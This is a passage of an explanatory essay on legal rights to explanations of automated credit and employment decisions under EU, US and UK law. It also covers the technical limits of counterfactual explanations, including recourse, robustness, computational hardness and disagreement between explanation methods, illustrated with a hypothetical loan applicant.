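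The agency claimed trade secrecy but never showed which information was secret, and it did not submit the material despite the court's repeated requests. The court rejected the claim and gave the agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

In September 2025 the Austrian authority decided a complaint about KSV1870, another credit agency. The privacy organisation noyb, which was behind the complaint, reports in *Austrian authority forbids unlawful credit scoring by KSV1870* (2025) that an automated rating had kept the complainant from getting an energy contract. The authority found the rating unlawful and reprimanded both the agency and the energy company for their lack of transparency. It ordered the agency to disclose the personal data and the statistical principles behind the score, and to make clear how much each input mattered. The order is much more specific than the CJEU's wording.

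Courts have been stricter about who can claim an explanation. In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled on the case of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The lower court had found that a bad score could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments, but had not established that anyone had made such a decision about this man. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the ruling, holding that the right to information about the logic depends on a concrete decision with a real effect.

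Ana could show that there was a decision because she has a letter of refusal. If the bank bought her score, she might also have to show that the score was decisive, but German courts disagree about who has to prove this. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth presumed that a company which pays for an agency's scores relies on them decisively, unless someone proves otherwise. In *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), the appeal court in Bamberg placed the burden on the claimant, who could offer only a vague suspicion that he had lost a tenancy because of his score. The Bamberg document was a preliminary notice that the court meant to dismiss his appeal.

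The Bamberg court had a point about tenancies, since a landlord may have had a better offer. For bank loans, the Bayreuth presumption seems fairer. The applicant can't see how the bank used the score, so requiring her to prove it before she may ask about it comes close to taking the right away.

The Bamberg court held that Article 15 does not require an agency to reveal all its processing steps and algorithms. That fits the CJEU's judgment, but an agency could misuse the Bamberg ruling to justify saying very little.

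### The main elements of the decision

Article 86 of the AI Act requires the deployer of an AI system to explain, when an affected person asks, the role the system played in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. This requirement covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

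Article 86 of the Act can apply even when the AI system did not make the decision alone. If software ranked Ana sixth for a job and a recruiter then chose the five people above her, the GDPR right might not apply, but Article 86 could. Article 86 also requires the company to describe the decision as a whole. At Ana's bank, that would plausibly include her score, the cut-off of 48 and whether a member of staff reviewed her file. A list of principal reasons could omit the cut-off and the reviewer's role.

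The Act doesn't define "main elements," so it's uncertain how much detail the phrase requires. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a bank could argue that Ana should use her other rights first.

Determining when Article 86 begins to apply takes some work. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The European Parliament and Council then postponed parts of the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force in July. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk systems in Annex III. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their original dates.

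Article 86 is in the Act's chapter on enforcement and remedies, not the chapter on high-risk systems, so a lawyer could argue that it has applied since August 2026. Another could argue that it applies only from December 2027, because the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems and the amended Act's rules for the Annex III systems apply from then. It is safer for anyone who hopes to rely on the right to assume the later date, and for companies to prepare for the earlier one.

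### The Consumer Credit Directive

The most useful EU rule for a refused borrower is probably the new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026 and covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. It gives consumers rights whenever a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. The assessment doesn't have to be solely automated, so Ana's bank can't avoid these rights by having a clerk confirm the refusal.

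If Ana asks, the bank must give her a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. She can also state her own view and ask the bank to review the assessment and the refusal. When the bank refuses her, it must tell her without delay, and say that it used automated processing, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how she can contest the decision.

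The directive explicitly requires an explanation of the assessment and of its effect on the outcome. Ana's bank would have to explain how her 36 points led to the refusal, which again involves the cut-off. The exact wording of her rights depends on national law, because each member state implements a directive through its own legislation. The directive covers only credit, so it doesn't help someone whom a hiring system has rejected.

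### Colorado, California and the United Kingdom

From 1 January 2027, two American states will have rules that cover decisions beyond credit. Colorado's SB 26-189 replaces the state's 2024 AI law, which would have required companies to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision in areas such as lending and employment. After an adverse decision, the new law instead requires a company to describe in plain language the decision and the automated system's role in it, and to tell the person how to correct wrong data and ask for human review. A company could describe the system's role accurately without naming the factor that led to that decision rather than another.

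California's privacy regulator has written rules on "automated decisionmaking technology", and according to Rijo the duties under them also begin on 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing and jobs, when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A company must notify people before using the technology on them. On request, it must also explain the technology's logic so that a person can understand how the system processed her data to produce its output.

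This is close to the GDPR's wording, but the Californian rules let companies leave out trade secrets without first submitting them to a regulator or court. The rules may also do little for people like Ana, and more for job applicants, because California's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks hold under a federal financial privacy law.

The United Kingdom relaxed its restrictions on automated decisions on 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with four new articles. As Rijo explains, companies may now make significant automated decisions except where they use special categories of data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell people about such decisions, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the outcome.

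People in the UK still have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. But the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments came after the UK had left the EU, so British courts may consider them but do not have to follow them. A bank in London could argue that it is enough to give a less detailed explanation than those judgments require.

### What regulators have punished

In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority imposed the largest penalty in this area, fining Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decisions about drivers, not for the quality of an explanation. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those with persistently low ratings. Drivers lost their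 income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022.

The authority found that Uber broke the law by making fully automated decisions that Article 22 prohibits and by telling drivers too little about its automated decision-making. Uber has stopped both practices and appealed the fine, but no court has yet given a final judgment.

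PPC Land calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, a little under half the legal maximum. Uber considers the fine disproportionate. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports Uber's figure of 126 drivers across Europe who lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions and cases of suspected fraud, and the Dutch regulator has not published a total.

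Neither violation depended on whether Uber gave a particular driver an accurate or specific reason. A company that employed genuine reviewers and described its system properly in advance might have avoided both findings and still sent suspended drivers vague messages. In the two Austrian cases, which did concern the quality of the explanation, both companies were ordered to explain themselves and one was also reprimanded.

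One very large fine and a few orders are too little evidence to establish a pattern, but there is a plausible reason to expect one. A regulator can find out fairly easily whether a human took part in a decision and whether the company told people about its system. But it would have to reconstruct what the system did to show that an explanation was wrong.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to implement by 2 December 2026, requires platforms to give workers, such as Uber drivers, written reasons when they restrict, suspend or close an account. This applies even if an automated system only supported the decision. Workers must receive the reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.

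### Who must explain what

| Law | Who must explain | What | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | Lender | Specific principal reasons | Anyone refused credit | In force; with the refusal or on request |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Company behind the automated decision, including an agency whose score was decisive | Procedure and principles actually applied | Person subject to a solely automated decision | In force; on request |
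| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Lender | The assessment, its logic and its effect on the decision | Consumer assessed partly or wholly by automated means | Since 20 November 2026; on request |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Platform | Written reasons | Worker whose account it restricts, suspends or closes | National laws due by 2 December 2026; by the day the decision takes effect |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Role of the AI system and main elements of the decision | Person adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system | Most safely from 2 December 2027; on request |
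| Colorado SB 26-189 | Company using the system | The decision and the system's part in it | Person who receives an adverse decision | From 1 January 2027; after the decision |
| California's rules | Business using the system | Logic that produced the output | Consumer subject to a significant decision | From 1 January 2027; on request |
| UK GDPR, as reformed | Company making the decision | That it made an automated decision, and the logic involved | Person subject to a significant automated decision | Since 5 February 2026; the logic on request |

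## Counterfactual explanations and their hidden assumptions

The CJEU gave no rule for choosing among several changes that would each have led to a different decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) had already proposed describing the smallest change that would have been enough. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000 a year and would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000.

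"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" argues that a company can help people understand a decision, contest it and get a different one next time without revealing how its model works. One model in the paper's experiments is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. It is tiny by modern standards but still has 941 adjustable numbers, and seeing them all would not help a customer understand a decision. However, anyone who can run the model can change an input and see whether the output changes.

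Under their definition, a counterfactual explanation states that the score would have been different if certain variables had had other values "and all other variables had remained constant". That last condition is easy to overlook. It is harmless when the explanation describes a past application, but it causes trouble when the applicant takes the explanation as advice.

### The smallest change

To find the smallest change, a computer searches for altered data x′ that make the following sum as small as possible:

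λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real data, x′ is the altered data, f(x′) is the score the model gives to x′, y′ is the score she needs, and d is the distance between x and x′. The first term penalises missing the target score, and the second penalises changing the data too much. λ (lambda) sets the balance between them. If λ is small, the search tends to change the data very little and miss the target, so the method raises λ in steps until the score is close enough.

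The distance needs a common scale for euros and years. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of spread, and add up the results. To calculate this deviation for income, the bank finds the median income, lists how far each customer's income is from it, and takes the median of those distances, which a few millionaires barely affect.

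Suppose the spreads at Ana's bank are €10,000 for income, €4,000 for debt and 3 years for time in the job. The three changes that would each have made up her missing 12 points then compare as follows:

| Change | Amount needed | Typical spread | Distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| More income | €12,000 | €10,000 | 1.2 |
| Less debt | €8,000 | €4,000 | 2.0 |
| More time in job | 3 years | 3 years | 1.0 |

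Time in the job has the smallest distance, so the bank would write that it would have approved her if she had been in her job for 5 years rather than 2.

The score approaches the cut-off of 48 as λ increases. With λ at 0.01, the formula gives about 2 extra years and a score of 43.8, which is still a refusal. With λ at 1, it gives 2.99 extra years and a score of 47.96. The score never quite reaches 48, so the bank has to round up the years or aim slightly above the cut-off, then run the model again to check.

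The explanation also depends on whether the bank squares the scaled changes before adding them. Without squaring, the answer tends to change only one or two features, which makes it easier to read. If the bank squared them, the change would be spread over all the features, and the bank would tell Ana to earn €4,286 more, owe €1,029 less and stay in her job a year and a half longer.

Wachter and colleagues tried several distance measures on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and admission test score. With an unscaled squared distance, the search produced earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, which no student could have. With the spread-scaled distance, it left the earlier averages unchanged and found a test score for each student that would have been enough for a prediction of average first-year grades. For the two black students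 in the example, it also changed their race to white.

That result is evidence that the model's predictions for these two students depended on race. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts the decision depended on.

### Other people's data set the scale

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that the "smallest" change depends on a somewhat arbitrary scale. One lender could treat a year in the job as worth $5,000 of income, while another with different customers could treat it as worth $10,000, and so they could give different explanations.

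This can happen even if the lenders use the same scoring rule. A second bank might use the same rule as Ana's bank, but its customers' time in their jobs might vary less, with a spread of 2 years. Three more years in her job would then have a distance of 1.5, so the smallest change would be €12,000 more income, at a distance of 1.2. Ana's data and score would be the same at both banks, but the first bank's letter would be about her time in her job and the second's about her income.

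Barocas and colleagues think changes should be compared by how much money, effort or time they would require of the person. Someone who could qualify for a loan either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in her job 6 months longer would do better to wait if the raise would take 6 months of gruelling work. If she needs the money now and can move to a better-paid job at once, it is more useful to tell her about income. These changes can also affect more than the loan. An applicant who wants a new job for its health insurance would lose out if she stayed in her current one to satisfy a lender.

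The bank knows little of this, so to tailor its advice it would have to ask Ana about her health, her family and her plans to study. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the bank would have to intrude on her life to respect her choices. They want the law to at least require lenders to disclose the method behind their explanations. Disclosure would let someone notice if a bank changed the scale, though the scale would be just as arbitrary.

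### Changes a person can make

Huang and Grote (2026) write in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that counterfactuals have become almost the only method researchers use to recommend recourse, meaning steps a person can take to get a different decision in future. In their example, a rejected job applicant learns that one more internship would have got her an interview and starts looking for one.

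An explanation meant to provide recourse must do more than describe a past decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, complain that counterfactuals show people where they need to get to, but not how to get there. They credit Ustun and colleagues with an early fix, which was to add feasibility constraints that stop the search from recommending impossible changes, such as becoming younger or changing race.

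Karimi and colleagues refine the idea by sorting features into three kinds. Some, such as race, can't change. Others, such as a credit score, change only as a result of something else, such as paying off a debt, so it makes no sense to tell someone to raise their score directly. The third kind, such as a bank balance, are features a person can act on. Some features can also change in only one direction, as age can only increase.

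Ana's time in the job increases by one year per year, and only while she stays. If the bank excluded changes that take longer than 12 months, it would rule out the 3 extra years, and the smallest change left would be to her income. But someone has to choose the 12-month limit, and the bank has to guess whether Ana could raise her income by €12,000 in that time.

Feasibility constraints can also hide what a decision depended on. If Wachter and colleagues had not let their search change race, the two black students would have received advice about grades or test scores and no sign that the model treated them differently. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations focused on what is easy to change may conceal that a decision depended largely on something nobody can change, and may lead people to believe that they had control over the outcome. A company therefore needs one search that may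 change anything, to find out what the decision depended on, and another restricted to feasible changes, to give advice.

A feasible change can still describe a person who could hardly exist. Searching for a counterfactual involves essentially the same calculation that researchers use to fool image-recognition systems, where a change too small for people to see can make the system put a picture in an entirely different category. Wachter and colleagues conclude that whether the altered data are possible matters at least as much as how close they are to the original.

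The usual fix is a plausibility constraint, which limits the search to profiles that resemble those of real people. The simplest version picks the nearest actual customer who got a loan. This assumes that the bank's past customers cover the range of possible profiles. An applicant unlike any of them, such as a recent immigrant with a high salary and no local job history, may get advice that is far more demanding than necessary.

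Ana's rule also makes advice safe because increasing a favourable feature never lowers the score. Every extra year in the job adds 4 points. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that has learned to favour people with 2 to 4 years in the job over people with 5 or more. If a lender with such a model told an applicant to stay another year, she could stay three more and be refused as a result. Developers can force a model to be monotonic, meaning that its score moves in only one direction as a feature rises, but they have to decide in advance which direction is right.

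### If Ana changes jobs

Suppose the bank tells Ana that it would have approved her if she had earned €52,000. She moves to a job that pays that much and applies again. Her time in the job is now 0, so she scores 52 − 12 + 0 = 40, and the bank refuses her again. She would have needed a new job at €60,000, a raise of €20,000 rather than €12,000.

| What Ana does | Income (€ thousand) | Debt (€ thousand) | Years in job | Score |
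|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Moves to a job at €52,000 and reapplies at once | 52 | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| Moves to a job at €60,000 and reapplies at once | 60 | 8 | 0 | 48 |
| Moves to a job at €52,000 and reapplies after 2 years | 52 | 8 | 2 | 48 |
| Stays, gets €2,000 more each year and reapplies after 2 years | 44 | 8 | 4 | 48 |
| Stays with no raise and reapplies after 3 years | 40 | 8 | 5 | 48 |

The bank's sentence was true because it assumed that everything else stayed constant, but it was poor advice. Moving to the €52,000 job would get her the loan only a year sooner than staying in her current job with no raise, and no sooner than staying there with modest raises.

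Barocas and colleagues use the same two features to show that real actions rarely change one input at a time. They add that a letter that mentions only income gives the applicant no reason to avoid changing jobs, since she may not know that the lender considers job tenure. Wachter and colleagues had already called their own assumption of independent variables "naive" and warned that a raise from a change of career may undermine the advice. They defend the assumption partly because accurate causal models are hard to build, and partly because counterfactuals can also help people spot errors in their data, where an error in one entry needn't affect the others.

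Karimi and colleagues propose causal recourse, which replaces the nearest counterfactual with the action that takes the least effort, after working out everything the action would cause. In their example, a lender adds an applicant's salary to five times her bank balance and requires a total of $225,000. She earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, for a total of $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

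But in this example people save 30% of their salary. The method uses that link in three steps:

1. It works out what the link leaves unexplained. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so $2,500 of her balance came from somewhere else.
2. It changes her salary, say to $85,000.
3. It recalculates whatever depends on salary. Her balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000.

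So a raise of $10,000 is enough, rather than the $25,000 in the ordinary counterfactual. Karimi and colleagues also tried the method on German credit data. For one 32-year-old man, the nearest counterfactual amounted to waiting six years, whereas the causal method's recommendation was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. Across 50 people whom the models had turned down, following the ordinary advice required on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. The researchers estimated the causal links themselves, and the causal method reduces effort by this much only if those links are real.

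Ana's case is harder than theirs. Their method treats an action as a change to one feature, and they left actions that change several at once, such as finding a better-paid job, to later work. A link from income to tenure wouldn't capture her situation, because a raise from her present employer doesn't change her tenure, while a raise from a new one resets it to zero. The bank would have to list "change employer" and "ask for a raise" as separate actions and model each. It would be easier to add the words "provided you stay in your present job" to its letter. That works for three features, but with 40, a full list of what must not change would be longer than the advice.

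Causal recourse also requires knowledge that perhaps nobody has. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that when an action affects other features, however much data a company has, it cannot in general guarantee the result without knowing the true equations linking those features. Their proof uses two causal models that make the same predictions for every possible observation and experiment, but different predictions about what would have happened to a particular person if one fact about her had been different.

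They offer two methods that settle for a high probability instead. The first assumes that the equations have a certain general form, averages over the many equations that fit the data, and recommends an action only if the predicted result clears the threshold with a margin. The second makes no assumption about the form of the equations and estimates how an action would affect people similar to the applicant on average. Both methods still need a diagram of which features affect which, and that has to come from expert knowledge. With the second method, Ana's bank could tell her what usually happens to people like her, which is useful but doesn't guarantee the same result for her.

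Ana's bank might try to avoid causal questions by promising her a change that works whatever happens to the rest of her data. Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that no method can always do this. An explainer can't satisfy three conditions at once: it always gives an answer, the answer consists only of values the person doesn't already have, and anyone with those values gets a different decision regardless of the rest of their data. Nearly all existing methods meet a weaker condition, that the decision changes if the rest of the person's data stay the same. At Ana's bank, a salary of €60,000 would still change the decision if she switched employers, but not if she took on a new €10,000 debt.

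### If the bank's model changes

If Ana follows the advice exactly, she will reapply in three years. Lenders routinely refit their models to new data, so the bank may score her differently by then. Suppose it has cut the value of each year in a job from 4 points to 3. With 5 years in her job, she would score 40 − 12 + 15 = 43, and the bank would still refuse her.

The advice itself may have caused the cut. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes actions that make a person more likely to repay from actions that only raise her score, such as opening dummy credit card accounts. Perhaps the bank's borrowers with long job tenure repaid their loans because they were reliable people, and their tenure was only a sign of that. If hundreds of refused applicants then stay in their jobs to raise their scores, tenure will predict repayment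 less well, the next model will give it less weight, and the advice will stop working for the people who followed it.

Avasarala and colleagues model this as a loop. The lender publishes a scoring rule, each applicant takes the action that raises their score the most for the least effort, these actions change both the applicants' data and their real ability to repay, and the lender fits a new rule to the result. They look for a stable rule, one that the lender would fit again after everyone had responded to it. Repeated refitting leads to such a rule if people's responses are weak enough. If people can change their data very easily, the proof no longer applies and the rule may keep changing.

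In their experiments on partly synthetic and real credit data, taking causes into account reduced the incentive to game the model. But the proofs assume a linear score, a particular formula for the cost of actions and a known causal diagram with no loops. A bank that lacks the diagram can't tell in advance which of its recommendations would make people better borrowers.

There are two ways to protect Ana. The first, which Wachter and colleagues suggest, is for a company to agree by contract to give a person the outcome she wanted if she meets the terms of the counterfactual within a set period. This needs no mathematics and gives her the certainty she wants, but the bank would have to lend based on a model it may no longer trust, perhaps in a recession. A bank would probably offer only short periods, which would rule out advice that takes three years to follow.

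The other way is a robust counterfactual, which recommends a somewhat larger change that would also satisfy other models. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, start from the fact that many models with different weights fit the same data almost equally well. Their method looks for the smallest change that passes under all of them, including the one least favourable to the applicant. For a linear model, the test is:

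score under the best model − √(2ε × x′ᵀH⁻¹x′) ≥ required score

The square root is a safety margin that grows with ε (epsilon), which sets how much worse than the best model another model can fit the data and still be considered. The margin also grows when the data leave the relevant weights uncertain, as measured by the matrix H.

As a simplified example, suppose the equally good models differ only in how many points they give Ana for each year in her job, between 3 and 5. Under the least favourable model, she scores 34 and needs 14 more points. She could get them by earning €14,000 more, a distance of 1.4, or by staying in the job another 4 years and 8 months, a distance of about 1.56. The smallest robust change is therefore to earn more, whereas the smallest ordinary change was to stay longer, and the advice differs because the bank is unsure how many points a year in the job should earn.

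This guarantee has its own assumptions. Someone has to choose ε, and a larger value protects more applicants but requires bigger changes from each. The method approximates the set of good models by an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, which is exact only for certain simple models. For neural networks, it varies only the last layer. The guarantee also covers only models that fit today's data about equally well, so it offers no protection if a recession changes the data or the bank raises its cut-off.

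### When the smallest change is too hard to find

For Ana's rule, the smallest change can be found by hand in a minute. The bank works out how large a change in each feature is needed to gain one point (0.1 for income, 0.17 for debt and 0.08 for time in the job) and picks the feature with the smallest. This shortcut doesn't work for more complicated models.

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects mathematical results on how hard these explanations are to compute. A computer can find them efficiently for some models, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, but for others the problem is NP-hard. Nobody knows an efficient method for any NP-hard problem, and finding one would prove that P = NP, which most experts believe is false.

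| Type of model | Finding the smallest change |
|---|---|
| Linear model, such as Ana's rule | Efficient |
| Single decision tree | Efficient |
| Monotonic model | Efficient |
| Nearest-neighbour model, which copies the outcomes of the most similar past cases | Hard for yes-or-no inputs; for amounts, it depends on the distance |
| Neural network with standard (ReLU) units | Hard |
| Several linear models or neural networks voting together | Hard |
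| Many decision trees added together | Hard |

Barceló and colleagues first proved the results for linear models and neural networks in 2020. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit is effectively on or off. Once we know which units are on, the network is linear and the problem is easy. But 40 units, the number in the law-school network, can be on or off in about a trillion combinations. Clever programs can rule out most of these, and exact methods exist for small networks, but the proofs mean no method can be relied on to stay fast as the network grows.

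Artelt and colleagues prove that it is also hard to guarantee an answer that is nearly the smallest for neural networks with a single hidden layer, sums of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a total in the formula of Wachter and colleagues that is within any fixed multiple of the best possible one, or even within a multiple that grows exponentially with the size of the model. The proof builds a hard logic puzzle into the model so that even a roughly good counterfactual would reveal the puzzle's solution.

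These results concern the worst case, and a typical loan model may be much easier than one built around a puzzle. The new proofs also assume yes-or-no inputs, such as whether the applicant owns a home. The question is largely open for amounts such as income, and nobody has published results on causal recourse. Artelt and colleagues call that gap alarming because people who receive counterfactuals need advice that works in the real world.

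The repairs described above can make counterfactuals harder to compute. Finding the smallest input change that flips a linear model's decision is efficient, but finding the smallest plausible change is NP-hard if the bank uses a neural network to judge plausibility. Finding a robust counterfactual for a neural network is also NP-hard. Turbal and colleagues keep their method fast by using the ellipsoid to approximate the true set of models, so their guarantee applies to the approximation.

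In practice, companies with complicated models use heuristic search, which tries promising changes and keeps the best one it finds. Some methods follow the slope of the score, as Wachter and colleagues do, and others imitate evolution by repeatedly combining candidate changes and selecting the best ones. Any of these methods can get stuck on an answer that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues start their search from several random points to reduce this risk, so two runs may give the same applicant different answers.

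A heuristic search can't guarantee that the change it finds is the smallest or close to it. A company using one could tell an applicant that she needed to earn €12,000 more when €2,000 would have been enough, and she would have no way to notice. A failed search also doesn't prove that no change would have helped. But the company can easily check that a change works by running the model once on the altered data.

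Artelt and colleagues suggest that in many applications researchers settle for a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of the best one. Where only the best will do, they suggest, companies may have to avoid some types of model. In a letter to an applicant, the difference is mostly in the wording. With its present rule, Ana's bank can truthfully write that 3 more years in her job was the smallest sufficient change on its chosen scale. If it replaced the rule with a neural network and a heuristic search, it could still write that 3 more years would have been enough, but it would have no grounds for saying that a smaller change would not have been.

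## When several explanations of one decision are all true

If Ana's bank had measured the size of changes on another scale, it could truthfully have named €12,000 more income as the smallest sufficient change, instead of 3 more years in her job. A company can reach different true explanations of one decision by changing the explanation method or its settings. The bank could also have used a different, equally accurate model, which might have rejected Ana for other reasons or approved her loan.

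### One method, different settings

The bank compared Ana's possible changes by dividing each one by the feature's typical spread. Another common method is to divide by the full range, the gap between the highest and lowest values among the bank's customers. Suppose the ranges are €200,000 for income, €20,000 for debt and 10 years for time in the job.

| Change | Distance using typical spread | Distance using full range |
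|---|---:|---:|
| €12,000 more income | 1.2 | **0.06** |
| €8,000 less debt | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 more years in job | **1.0** | 0.3 |

Income now replaces time in the job as the closest change. The range depends only on the highest and lowest incomes, so one very high earner can make every raise look small. If the richest customers left and the income range shrank to €30,000, the same raise would have a distance of 0.4, and time in the job would be closest again.

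Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) give an example with higher stakes in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. A 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 is refused a loan, and any one of five changes would have got it for her. The change that alters the fewest features is to earn €28,000 and be a man. By a distance measure that scales amounts by their range, the closest change is to earn €26,000, have a permanent job and be a year older, though only by a small margin (1.025 against 1.044). Both measures are standard, so a lender that wanted to keep gender out of its letter could pick the second.

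Some methods also draw random samples, so their results depend on the seed, the number that starts the random sequence. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tests how grouping ages into bands affects SHAP and LIME explanations. Grouping changed SHAP's attributions more than rerunning SHAP with a new seed did. With LIME, a new seed usually had the larger effect, and explanations for the same person varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. Someone who asked for a LIME explanation twice could get two different answers even if nothing about her or the model had changed.

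### Different methods, same model

Two attribution methods can give different results even for a rule as simple as the one at Ana's bank. LIME, in its simplest form, reports a slope, which is the number of points one more unit of a feature would add. SHAP compares Ana's points with those of the average applicant, who here earns €45,000, owes €6,000 and has 5 years in the job.

| Feature | LIME: points per extra unit | SHAP: points compared with the average |
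|---|---:|---:|
| Income (€ thousand) | 1 | −5 |
| Debt (€ thousand) | −1.5 | −3 |
| Years in job | 4 | −12 |

Both columns are correct. Time in the job has the largest number in each, but the second largest is debt with LIME and income with SHAP, so if a letter gave two reasons, the second would depend on the method.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two nearly always used several methods to explain one prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One recalled a loan denial where a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

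The researchers turned these complaints into measures. Feature agreement, for instance, is the share of top features that two methods have in common. For Ana's top two features it is 50%, because both lists include time in the job but differ on the other feature. Rank agreement counts only shared features that have the same position in both lists.

They then compared six attribution methods on eight models and four datasets, including records of 4,937 criminal defendants and 1,000 German loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some people, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. Disagreement was generally stronger in the loan data, which had 20 features rather than 7. When the researchers showed practitioners and academics conflicting explanations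 and asked which they would rely on, 86% of the answers either used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or were that the respondent didn't know.

More recent measurements look similar. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared 8 of their 10 most important features. But they ranked only 20 of the 28 pairs of those shared features in the same order, and LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned their home, ranked eleventh with SHAP. These rankings cover all applicants together, so they don't show how often the methods would disagree about one person. *XALIGN* (2026) compares LIME with two versions of SHAP on credit data. All three gave consistent results for the length and size of the loan. LIME and one version of SHAP showed negative effects for several of the middle and older age groups, while the other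 version showed almost none.

Counterfactual methods disagree too. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, ran ten of them on one applicant in an Australian credit dataset and got widely varying answers. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, compared ten counterfactual methods, SHAP and a rule-finding method called Anchors on 40 datasets and two types of model. With 200 cases for each pairing of dataset and model, this produced 192,000 explanations.

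In one case, a model predicted that a 26-year-old widow would earn less than $50,000 a year. One method changed a single feature, giving her a capital gain of $8,614. Another changed her to a 44-year-old self-employed man from Portugal with a doctorate. A third found no answer. Together, the methods changed 13 of her 14 features.

On average, 99.6% of features were missing from at least one counterfactual explanation of a case, so a company with all ten methods could leave out almost any feature it liked. But a short explanation leaves out most features anyway. The method that gave the shortest explanations changed only about 15% of features, so it alone left out about 85%. The share of features that appeared in at least one explanation is more informative, and it averaged 62% for one type of model and 63% for the other.

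Brughmans and colleagues suggest that counterfactual methods may disagree more than attribution methods. They point out that Krishna and colleagues found 100% feature agreement among the top seven features, but the defendants' records contained only seven features, so any two methods had to pick the same seven.

Disagreement between counterfactuals doesn't mean that any of them is false. Each describes a different part of the boundary between refusal and approval.

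### Equally accurate models

Suppose a second lender multiplies income in thousands by 0.9, subtracts debt in thousands and adds 10 points for every year in the job. It also requires 48 points. Ana scores 36 − 8 + 20 = 48 there and gets her loan.

The second rule is stricter than the first for some applicants. Eva earns €52,000, owes nothing and has just started a new job. She scores 52 at Ana's bank, which would lend to her, but 46.8 at the second lender, which would not. If Ana and Eva would both repay, each rule turns away one good customer, so their cases give no reason to prefer either rule.

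Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models decide the same person's case differently. Models can also make the same decision for different reasons, which *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls procedural multiplicity. If Ana had been in her job for only 1 year, both lenders would have refused her, but she would have needed 4 more years in the job for her bank to approve her and only 1 more for the other lender. The paper describes two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for everyone, although gender influenced one of them and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history.

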